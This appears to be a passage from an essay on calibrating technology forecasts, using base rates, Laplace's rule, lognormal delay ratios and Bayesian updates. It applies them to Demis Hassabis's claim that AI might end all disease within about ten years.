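Suppose a machine needs ten parts and one of them works. Even if each of the other nine has a 90% chance of being ready in ten years, the chance that all of them will be is only:

0.9⁹ = 39%

This is the reverse of the pessimist's mistake. A fair estimate has to count both the steps that must all succeed, which lower the probability, and the alternative routes, which raise it.

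### Do people predict milestones within their own lifetimes?

The lifetime hypothesis began with Pattie Maes, an MIT researcher, who said in a 1993 talk that colleagues who hoped to copy their minds into computers expected this to become possible at about the time they turned 70. She did not keep the data. Kevin Kelly later proposed a general law, in *The Maes-Garreau Point* on The Technium, that most favourable predictions about technology fall within the forecaster's lifetime. He collected predicted dates for the "Singularity", the arrival of superhuman AI, and found that half fell within the forecaster's lifetime, but only if everyone lived to 100.

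The MIRI database allows a better test. If all forecasters named the year they would turn 80, a 30-year-old would predict a wait of 50 years and a 70-year-old a wait of ten, so the correlation between age and predicted wait would be −1. AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* gives the actual correlation as −0.017, which is practically zero. Armstrong and Sotala found that 12 of 55 predicted dates fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death, but about 11 would do so by chance if the dates were spread evenly over 50 years.

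The hypothesis may still hold for predictions about mind copying, which could save the forecaster's life in a way that human-level AI alone would not. But it is little help in judging ten-year predictions, since most forecasters expect to live another ten years whatever they are predicting.

### How to spot each bias

| Bias | Sign in the claim or the record | Adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| Memorable failures | The cases come from anecdotes or lists of famous mistakes | Raise the hit rate |
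| Memorable successes | The forecaster or an admirer chose the cases | Lower the hit rate |
| Early dates reach print | The speaker volunteered the date instead of answering a survey | Move the date later, by less than a decade for human-level AI |
| Optimists become experts | The speaker chose a field because of its promise | Move the date somewhat later, and compare it with neighbouring fields |
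| Vague claims dropped | The judge scored only some of the claims | Give a range for the hit rate |
| Unmet milestones left out | The average delay covers only finished cases | Lengthen the delay |
| Planning fallacy | The speaker describes a plan but no similar past projects | Move the date later and keep the range wide |
| Selection of the fastest plan | The project won a competition against slower plans | Move the date later |
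| Rewards for promising much | The speaker gets money or votes before the date arrives | Move the date later, and look for an estimate from someone with no stake |
| Scaling up one part | A prototype works, but nobody has listed the missing parts | Lower the probability |
| Fixing on one route | A sceptic rules out only one method | Raise the probability |
| Lifetime hypothesis | The date falls near the speaker's expected death | None |

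These adjustments overlap, so adding them all up would overcorrect. The 45% delay for dams, for example, already includes the effects of optimism, deliberate distortion and the choice of attractive plans. Adding extra years to that figure for the planner's optimism would count the same delay twice.

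## Putting a probability on a new ten-year claim

In April 2025 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, suggested on American television that AI might end all disease within about ten years. Nobody can check that claim before 2035, but people have to decide now how much to rely on it. Hassabis deserves a serious hearing because he shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts protein shapes, and also runs Isomorphic Labs, a company that designs drugs with AI.

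### What Hassabis said

In an interview for the CBS programme *60 Minutes*, Hassabis said that designing one drug takes ten years and billions of dollars on average, and that AI might cut the time to months or even weeks. He then said that "one day maybe we can cure all diseases with the help of AI" (Fanatical Futurist, 2025). When the interviewer asked whether AI could end disease altogether, Hassabis replied, "I think that's within reach," and added, "Maybe within the next decade or so, I don't see why not" (Business Today, *AI could eradicate all disease in just 10 years*, 2025).

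Almost every phrase of that answer contains a hedge. "Maybe" avoids a commitment, "or so" blurs the deadline, and "I don't see why not" means only that he knows of no obstacle. "Within reach" is the hardest to interpret, because the ten years could be the wait until disease has ended or until ending it becomes a realistic project. Business Today's headline kept only "could" and turned "the next decade or so" into "just 10 years". CBS News' *What's next in artificial intelligence according to a tech visionary* kept the ambiguity by stating that the end of disease could be within reach in the next decade.

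Hassabis has since left out the date. At Google's 2026 developer conference, he spoke of "the goal of one day solving all disease", according to Feedbagel's *Google DeepMind CEO claims goal of "solving all disease"* (2026). "Solving" is vague too. When the interviewer in Fortune's *How Demis Hassabis is leading Google through an innovator's dilemma* (2026) pointed out that he says "solve" instead of "cure", Hassabis did not explain the difference.

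Dario Amodei has similarly predicted that AI could help cure most diseases in five to ten years (Mion, 2026, *Anthropic CEO says AI could cure most major diseases within next decade*). Curing most diseases is easier than curing all of them, but someone judging the prediction would have to decide whether to count diseases or patients.

### Criteria for a strong and a weak reading

Dan Luu would refuse to grade Hassabis's claim, because no outcome can prove a "maybe" wrong. A reader can still write resolution criteria for the event itself and estimate its probability.

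| | Strong reading | Weak reading |
|---|---|---|
| Event | Every known disease has an approved cure or a vaccine that prevents it | One major disease that had no cure in 2025 has an approved cure designed by AI |
| Which diseases | All those in the World Health Organization's classification in April 2025 | Any of them that killed more than 100,000 people in 2024 |
| Test of a cure | 90% of patients in a trial are free of the disease a year after treatment ends | More than half are |
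| Evidence | Decisions by the US or EU drug regulator, and published trials | The same, plus records showing that an AI model proposed the molecule |
| Deadline | 30 April 2035 | 30 April 2035 |

The strong reading is closer to what most viewers would have understood, though it is still lenient, since an approved cure may not reach everyone who needs it. The weak reading requires only that AI has produced at least one result of the kind that would put the end of disease within reach. A judge could also report whether either event happened by 2037, to allow for "or so", but the main verdict should use the ten-year deadline.

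### Medicine and AI as reference classes

Medicine's track record suggests a low probability. Ineichen and colleagues found that only about 5% of therapies tested in animals had won approval. Hassabis himself told Fortune that a drug takes ten years on average to get from a biological target to the market and that only about 10% succeed. The record for ending diseases altogether is worse, since people have eradicated only one human disease, smallpox.

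Simple arithmetic is enough to reject the strong reading. Suppose there were only 100 diseases, and each had a 95% chance of a cure by 2035. If the chances were independent, the probability of curing them all would be:

0.95¹⁰⁰ = 0.6%

Better AI would help with many diseases at once, so the chances are not independent. But the official classification lists thousands of diseases, and for many of them 95% is far too high. A probability well below 1% is reasonable.

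Recent forecasts have instead underestimated AI progress. The researchers surveyed in 2016 were decades too late about advanced mathematics, and both groups in the 2022 tournament underestimated AI. In late 2025, LEAP's panel did the same on a set of hard programming problems. According to Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert expected the best model to solve 14% of them in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. A reader commented that this was five problems out of 15, and that earlier models had already solved three of the 15 between them. The sample is small, but the model still reached 33% almost five years earlier than the median expert expected.

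The estimates from medicine and AI differ so much because they cover different parts of the work. AI may design a molecule much faster than chemists can, but doctors still have to test it on people. If trials and approval take six years, a cure would have to enter trials by April 2029 to be approved by April 2035.

That leaves little time even if Hassabis is right about AI. On *60 Minutes* he said human-level AI, or AGI, was five to ten years away. The Paper (2026), a Chinese news site, reported in October that he had shortened his estimate to two to three years, or about 2028 to 2029. A drug designed by such a system would barely enter trials in time. LEAP's experts are far more cautious. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that their median probability of AGI before 2100 was 80%, and that they gave it a 25% chance of arriving by 2039 if it comes. Multiplying the two gives about a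 20% chance of AGI by 2039.

### Starting from a hit rate

The simplest method takes the hit rate of similar claims and corrects it for the size of the sample. If h of n past claims came true, the estimate for the next one is:

(h + 1) ÷ (n + 2)

This is Laplace's rule of succession, named after the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. It starts by treating every possible hit rate p, from 0 to 1, as equally likely. It then weights each one by the chance that it would have produced the observed record, and takes the average:

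∫ p × pʰ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʰ dp ÷ ∫ pʰ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʰ dp = (h + 1) ÷ (n + 2)

The effect is the same as adding one imaginary hit and one imaginary miss to the record. It matters most in small samples.

| Past claims or cases | Hits | Raw rate | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decided claims about Blue Brain and the Human Brain Project | 0 of 4 | 0% | 17% |
| Executives' dates for self-driving cars, by Brooks's count | 0 of 18 | 0% | 5% |
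| Medical promises of 1979–1983 in wide use by 2003 | 1 of 101 | 1% | 2% |
| Cancer therapies tested in animals and later approved | 3 of 15 | 20% | 24% |

Four misses in a row are weak evidence of a low hit rate, because they would happen 6% of the time even if the true rate were 50%. Eighteen misses are much stronger evidence, though the self-driving forecasts were not independent, because many executives relied on the same technology.

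The rule cannot correct for a badly chosen reference class. With no past cases, it gives 50%, which would be an absurd probability for the end of all disease. It also treats each claim as a single attempt, but the weak reading comes true if any one of many drugs succeeds.

### Starting from a delay ratio

The other method estimates how late a milestone is likely to be. It assumes that delay ratios follow a *lognormal* distribution, meaning that their logarithms follow a bell curve. This suits delays because a ratio cannot fall below zero but has no upper limit. If the median ratio is m, a ratio of 2m or more is as likely as a ratio of m/2 or less.

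The method needs one more number, the spread s. With s = 1, about two thirds of ratios lie between m ÷ 2.7 and m × 2.7. A milestone arrives on time if its delay ratio is 1 or less, and the logarithm of 1 is 0, so the probability is:

P(on time) = Φ(−ln m ÷ s)

ln is the natural logarithm, and Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given value. If m = 2 and s = 1, that value is −ln 2, or about −0.69, and about 24% of the curve lies below it.

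The formula assumes that every milestone eventually arrives. Multiplying the result by 1 − q, where q is the chance that the milestone never arrives, corrects for this. Japan's surveys suggest a starting value of about 30% for q, because roughly that share of their topics had still not come true decades later.

After five years without success, the forecaster should remove the cases in which the milestone would have arrived by then. If F₅ and F₁₀ are the chances of arrival within five and ten years, before allowing for q, the new probability is:

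(1 − q) × (F₁₀ − F₅) ÷ (1 − (1 − q) × F₅)

The table applies this to a ten-year promise, with s = 1. The values are illustrative because nobody has measured m, s and q on a representative set of technology predictions.

| Median delay ratio m | On time, if it always arrives | With a 30% chance of never | After five years without success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 35% | 22% |
| 1.5 | 34% | 24% | 16% |
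| 2 | 24% | 17% | 12% |

If five years pass without the predicted development, the probability that it arrives on time falls by only about a third, because most on-time arrivals would come in the second half of the decade. The probability that it never arrives rises slightly, from 30% to 33% if m is 1.5.

The probability depends on the spread, s, as well as the median, m. If m is 2 and every milestone eventually arrives, the chance of being on time is 8% with s = 0.5 but 32% with s = 1.5. A forecaster who is very unsure how late a milestone will be should therefore give a probability closer to 50% than one who is confident it will be late.

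### An estimate for the weak reading

A median delay ratio of 1.5 is close to the ratios for large dams and for Brin's promise about self-driving cars. Combined with a 30% chance that the claim never comes true, it would give the weak reading a probability of 24%. Counting attempts provides a check on that figure.

Hassabis told Fortune that Isomorphic had about 17 drug programmes and planned to run hundreds eventually. If each programme has a 10% chance of approval, half of approvals come within ten years, and one approved drug in 20 cures a major disease instead of only controlling it, then each programme's chance of producing such a cure within ten years is 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.05, or 0.25%. In an optimistic case, where AI doubles the chance of approval to 20% and 90% of approvals come in time, the chance rises to 0.9%. The chance of at least one such cure is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, where p is the chance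 for one programme and n is the number of programmes.

| AI drug programmes, all companies | Medical record continues | AI doubles success and speeds approval |
|---|---|---|
| 17 | 4% | 14% |
| 100 | 22% | 60% |
| 300 | 53% | 93% |

The number of programmes affects the answer more than the choice between the medical record and the optimistic case does. With 100 programmes, giving the medical record three quarters of the weight and the optimistic case one quarter produces a probability of 31%. That is probably too high, because programmes that use similar AI models may fail together, and those that start in 2028 will have only seven years.

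About 25% is a reasonable starting probability. The two calculations roughly agree, but this supports the figure only weakly because both depend on guesses. For example, assuming one cure in ten instead of one in 20 would raise the second figure considerably.

### When inside knowledge should count

Hassabis knows far more about AI and drug design than an outsider working from base rates. How much his knowledge should change the estimate depends on how much more common a favourable sign is among projects that succeed than among those that fail. Multiplying the odds by that ratio gives the new odds. For example, a probability of 25% is odds of 1 to 3. A sign three times as common among successes would raise the odds to 3 to 3, or 50%, while one only 1.2 times as common would raise the probability to 29%.

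A *working prototype* is weak evidence by itself, since Markram had one and so did Simon and Newell, but it does show that a method can work. At Stanford in June 2026, Hassabis recalled that DeepMind's first game-playing system went months without winning a point at Pong, and that he wondered whether the company was ten or 20 years too early. Once the system won points, it soon won games. "If you get a foothold," he said, you can usually improve from there (McDowell, 2026). DeepMind's system was already attempting the whole task, though, whereas Blue Brain's rat column was only one part of a brain.

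A *measured trend* is better evidence if it tracks the quantity that the milestone requires. IBM had such a trend in computing power, and its simulation reached human scale early, but computing power didn't grow fast enough to run the simulation in real time. So even when *the remaining task is only scale*, a forecaster has to calculate whether the trend is steep enough.

*AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science* (Hassabis and Manyika, 2026) gives a checklist for identifying problems that suit current AI methods: a huge number of possible solutions, enough data or a simulator to learn from, and a clear objective to optimise. Protein folding had all three. An average protein could take about 10³⁰⁰ shapes, biologists had already worked out some 150,000 structures, and a program could search for the shape with the least free energy.

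Curing all disease satisfies only part of the checklist. There are many possible drugs to search, but no database records how each would affect a whole person, and "health" is not a single number to maximise. Hassabis hopes a simulated cell could replace many laboratory experiments, but AlphaFold 3, the 2024 version of the system, models molecules only in pairs. He expects the next models to cover a chain of interactions, then perhaps a yeast cell, then part of a more complex organism and eventually a whole one. Those models need new methods and data as well as larger computers.

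Isomorphic has measured an improvement in one part of the task. In the company's own tests, its drug-design engine correctly predicted how a small molecule sits on a protein in about half of the hardest cases, compared with a quarter for AlphaFold 3. MoveTheNeedle.news' *Isomorphic Labs raises $5bn for AI drug design as first trials approach* (2026) notes that the gap was smaller for more familiar structures. The improvement is a reason to expect better candidate drugs, but it does not show how many will work in patients.

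The company's slow progress towards trials is a reason for caution. In July 2025, *Alphabet's Isomorphic Labs has grand ambitions to 'solve all diseases' with AI* (Nolan, 2025) described it as preparing for its first human trials. Hassabis had said that its drugs would be in clinical trials by the end of that year, but in January 2026 he moved the date to the end of 2026 (Reuters, *Google-backed Isomorphic Labs delays clinical trial timeline*, 2026). In November, Isomorphic Labs (2026) raised $5 billion and described its first programmes as still moving "towards clinical trials". By then the delay ratio was already about 1.9, even if Hassabis made the original promise on the first day of 2025. One late start is weak evidence about a cure in 2035, but it gives no reason to raise the estimate above 25%.

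### When a field changes pace

Base rates mislead when the past no longer resembles the present. Hassabis told a Stanford audience that before AlphaFold, most people thought protein folding was at least 10 or 20 years from a solution because they lacked the data and algorithms. DeepMind began work in 2016 and had largely solved the problem by 2020. LEAP's sceptics relied on 25 years of slow progress on the Millennium Prize Problems, and AI solved one within about a year. In both cases, the old rate of progress came from people working without the AI systems that later succeeded.

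Hassabis expects AGI to have ten times the impact of the Industrial Revolution and to arrive ten times faster. If he is right, ten-year approval times will predict progress in medicine as poorly as the record of human mathematicians predicted AI's progress in mathematics.

The strongest objection is that a computer can check a mathematical proof in hours or days, but it takes years to find out whether a drug keeps patients healthy. Suppose that a drug takes ten years to develop, with four spent on design and six on trials and approval. Cutting the four years to one month would reduce the total to 6.1 years, making the process only about 1.6 times faster. People in the industry also expect gradual change. Newsroom America, summarising an article in *MIT Technology Review* in December 2026, contrasts Amodei's promise of cures with the view of Pfizer's Chris Boshoff, who describes AI spreading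 quietly through drug development.

Optimists can fairly reply that cheaper drug design could let companies make many more attempts. At Stanford, Hassabis said it could cut the cost of a drug from billions of dollars to tens of millions or less. Going from 17 programmes to 300 raises the chance of a cure from 4% to 53%, even if each programme is no more likely to succeed than before. But trials account for much of a drug's cost, so the saving depends on making trials cheaper or sending fewer bad candidates into them.

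A forecaster can combine the old rate with a new one by giving each a weight. In the 31% estimate, faster progress has a quarter of the weight, which new evidence can change. The most useful evidence would be the success rate of AI-designed drugs in large trials. Another record score in protein modelling should change the weight much less, because AI was already expected to improve at design.

### Writing a scorable prediction

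Hassabis's words left a judge to supply almost everything. A speaker who wants a fair verdict can do that work in advance.

The claim needs written criteria that define even ordinary technical terms. According to Quartz (2026), Hassabis said in May 2026 that he "misspoke" when he promised clinical trials by the end of 2025, and that he had meant pre-clinical trials, which take place before a drug reaches people. Writing "the first volunteer receives the drug" would have prevented the confusion.

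Hassabis has come closer to a usable test for AGI. He suggests training an AI system on information from before 1911 and seeing whether it discovers general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. A judge would still need to know how many attempts the system gets and whether anyone may give it hints.

**A ten-year claim should come with a probability**, because "maybe" could mean 5% or 50%. The probability should apply to one event and one date, so a speaker who wants to cover both a strong and a weak reading of the claim needs two numbers.

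**A forecaster can set intermediate checks.** Hassabis told Fortune that any very ambitious project needs "waypoints" to show that it is going in the right direction. Such checks are most useful when the forecaster states beforehand how each result would change the final probability. The table gives an example with illustrative probabilities.

| Event | Due | Evidence | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
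| A volunteer receives a drug designed by Isomorphic | End of 2027 | Public trial register | 84% |
| AI-designed cure for one major disease | April 2035 | Regulator's decision and trial results | 25% |
| Cure or vaccine for every disease | April 2035 | Regulators' decisions and trial results | Under 1% |

The 84% assumes that Isomorphic would pass the first check in 95% of the futures in which the weak reading comes true, and in 80% of the others. If Isomorphic misses the check, the 25% should fall to:

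0.25 × 0.05 ÷ (0.25 × 0.05 + 0.75 × 0.20) = 8%

If Isomorphic passes, the probability rises only to 28%, because most futures without a cure also include a first trial.

**A prediction should name its judge.** LEAP's question about AGI does this well. It resolves according to whether most panellists agree that a commercial system can outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must do so on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The weakness is the deadline of 2100. Few of today's panellists will live to see it, so a prediction that far ahead also needs a rule for choosing their successors.

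A judge should keep every version of a forecast and score each one against its own dates. Otherwise, a forecaster could keep revising until the event happens and take credit for the last attempt. Hassabis's estimate for AGI, for example, moved from 2030–2035 to about 2028–2029 in 18 months.
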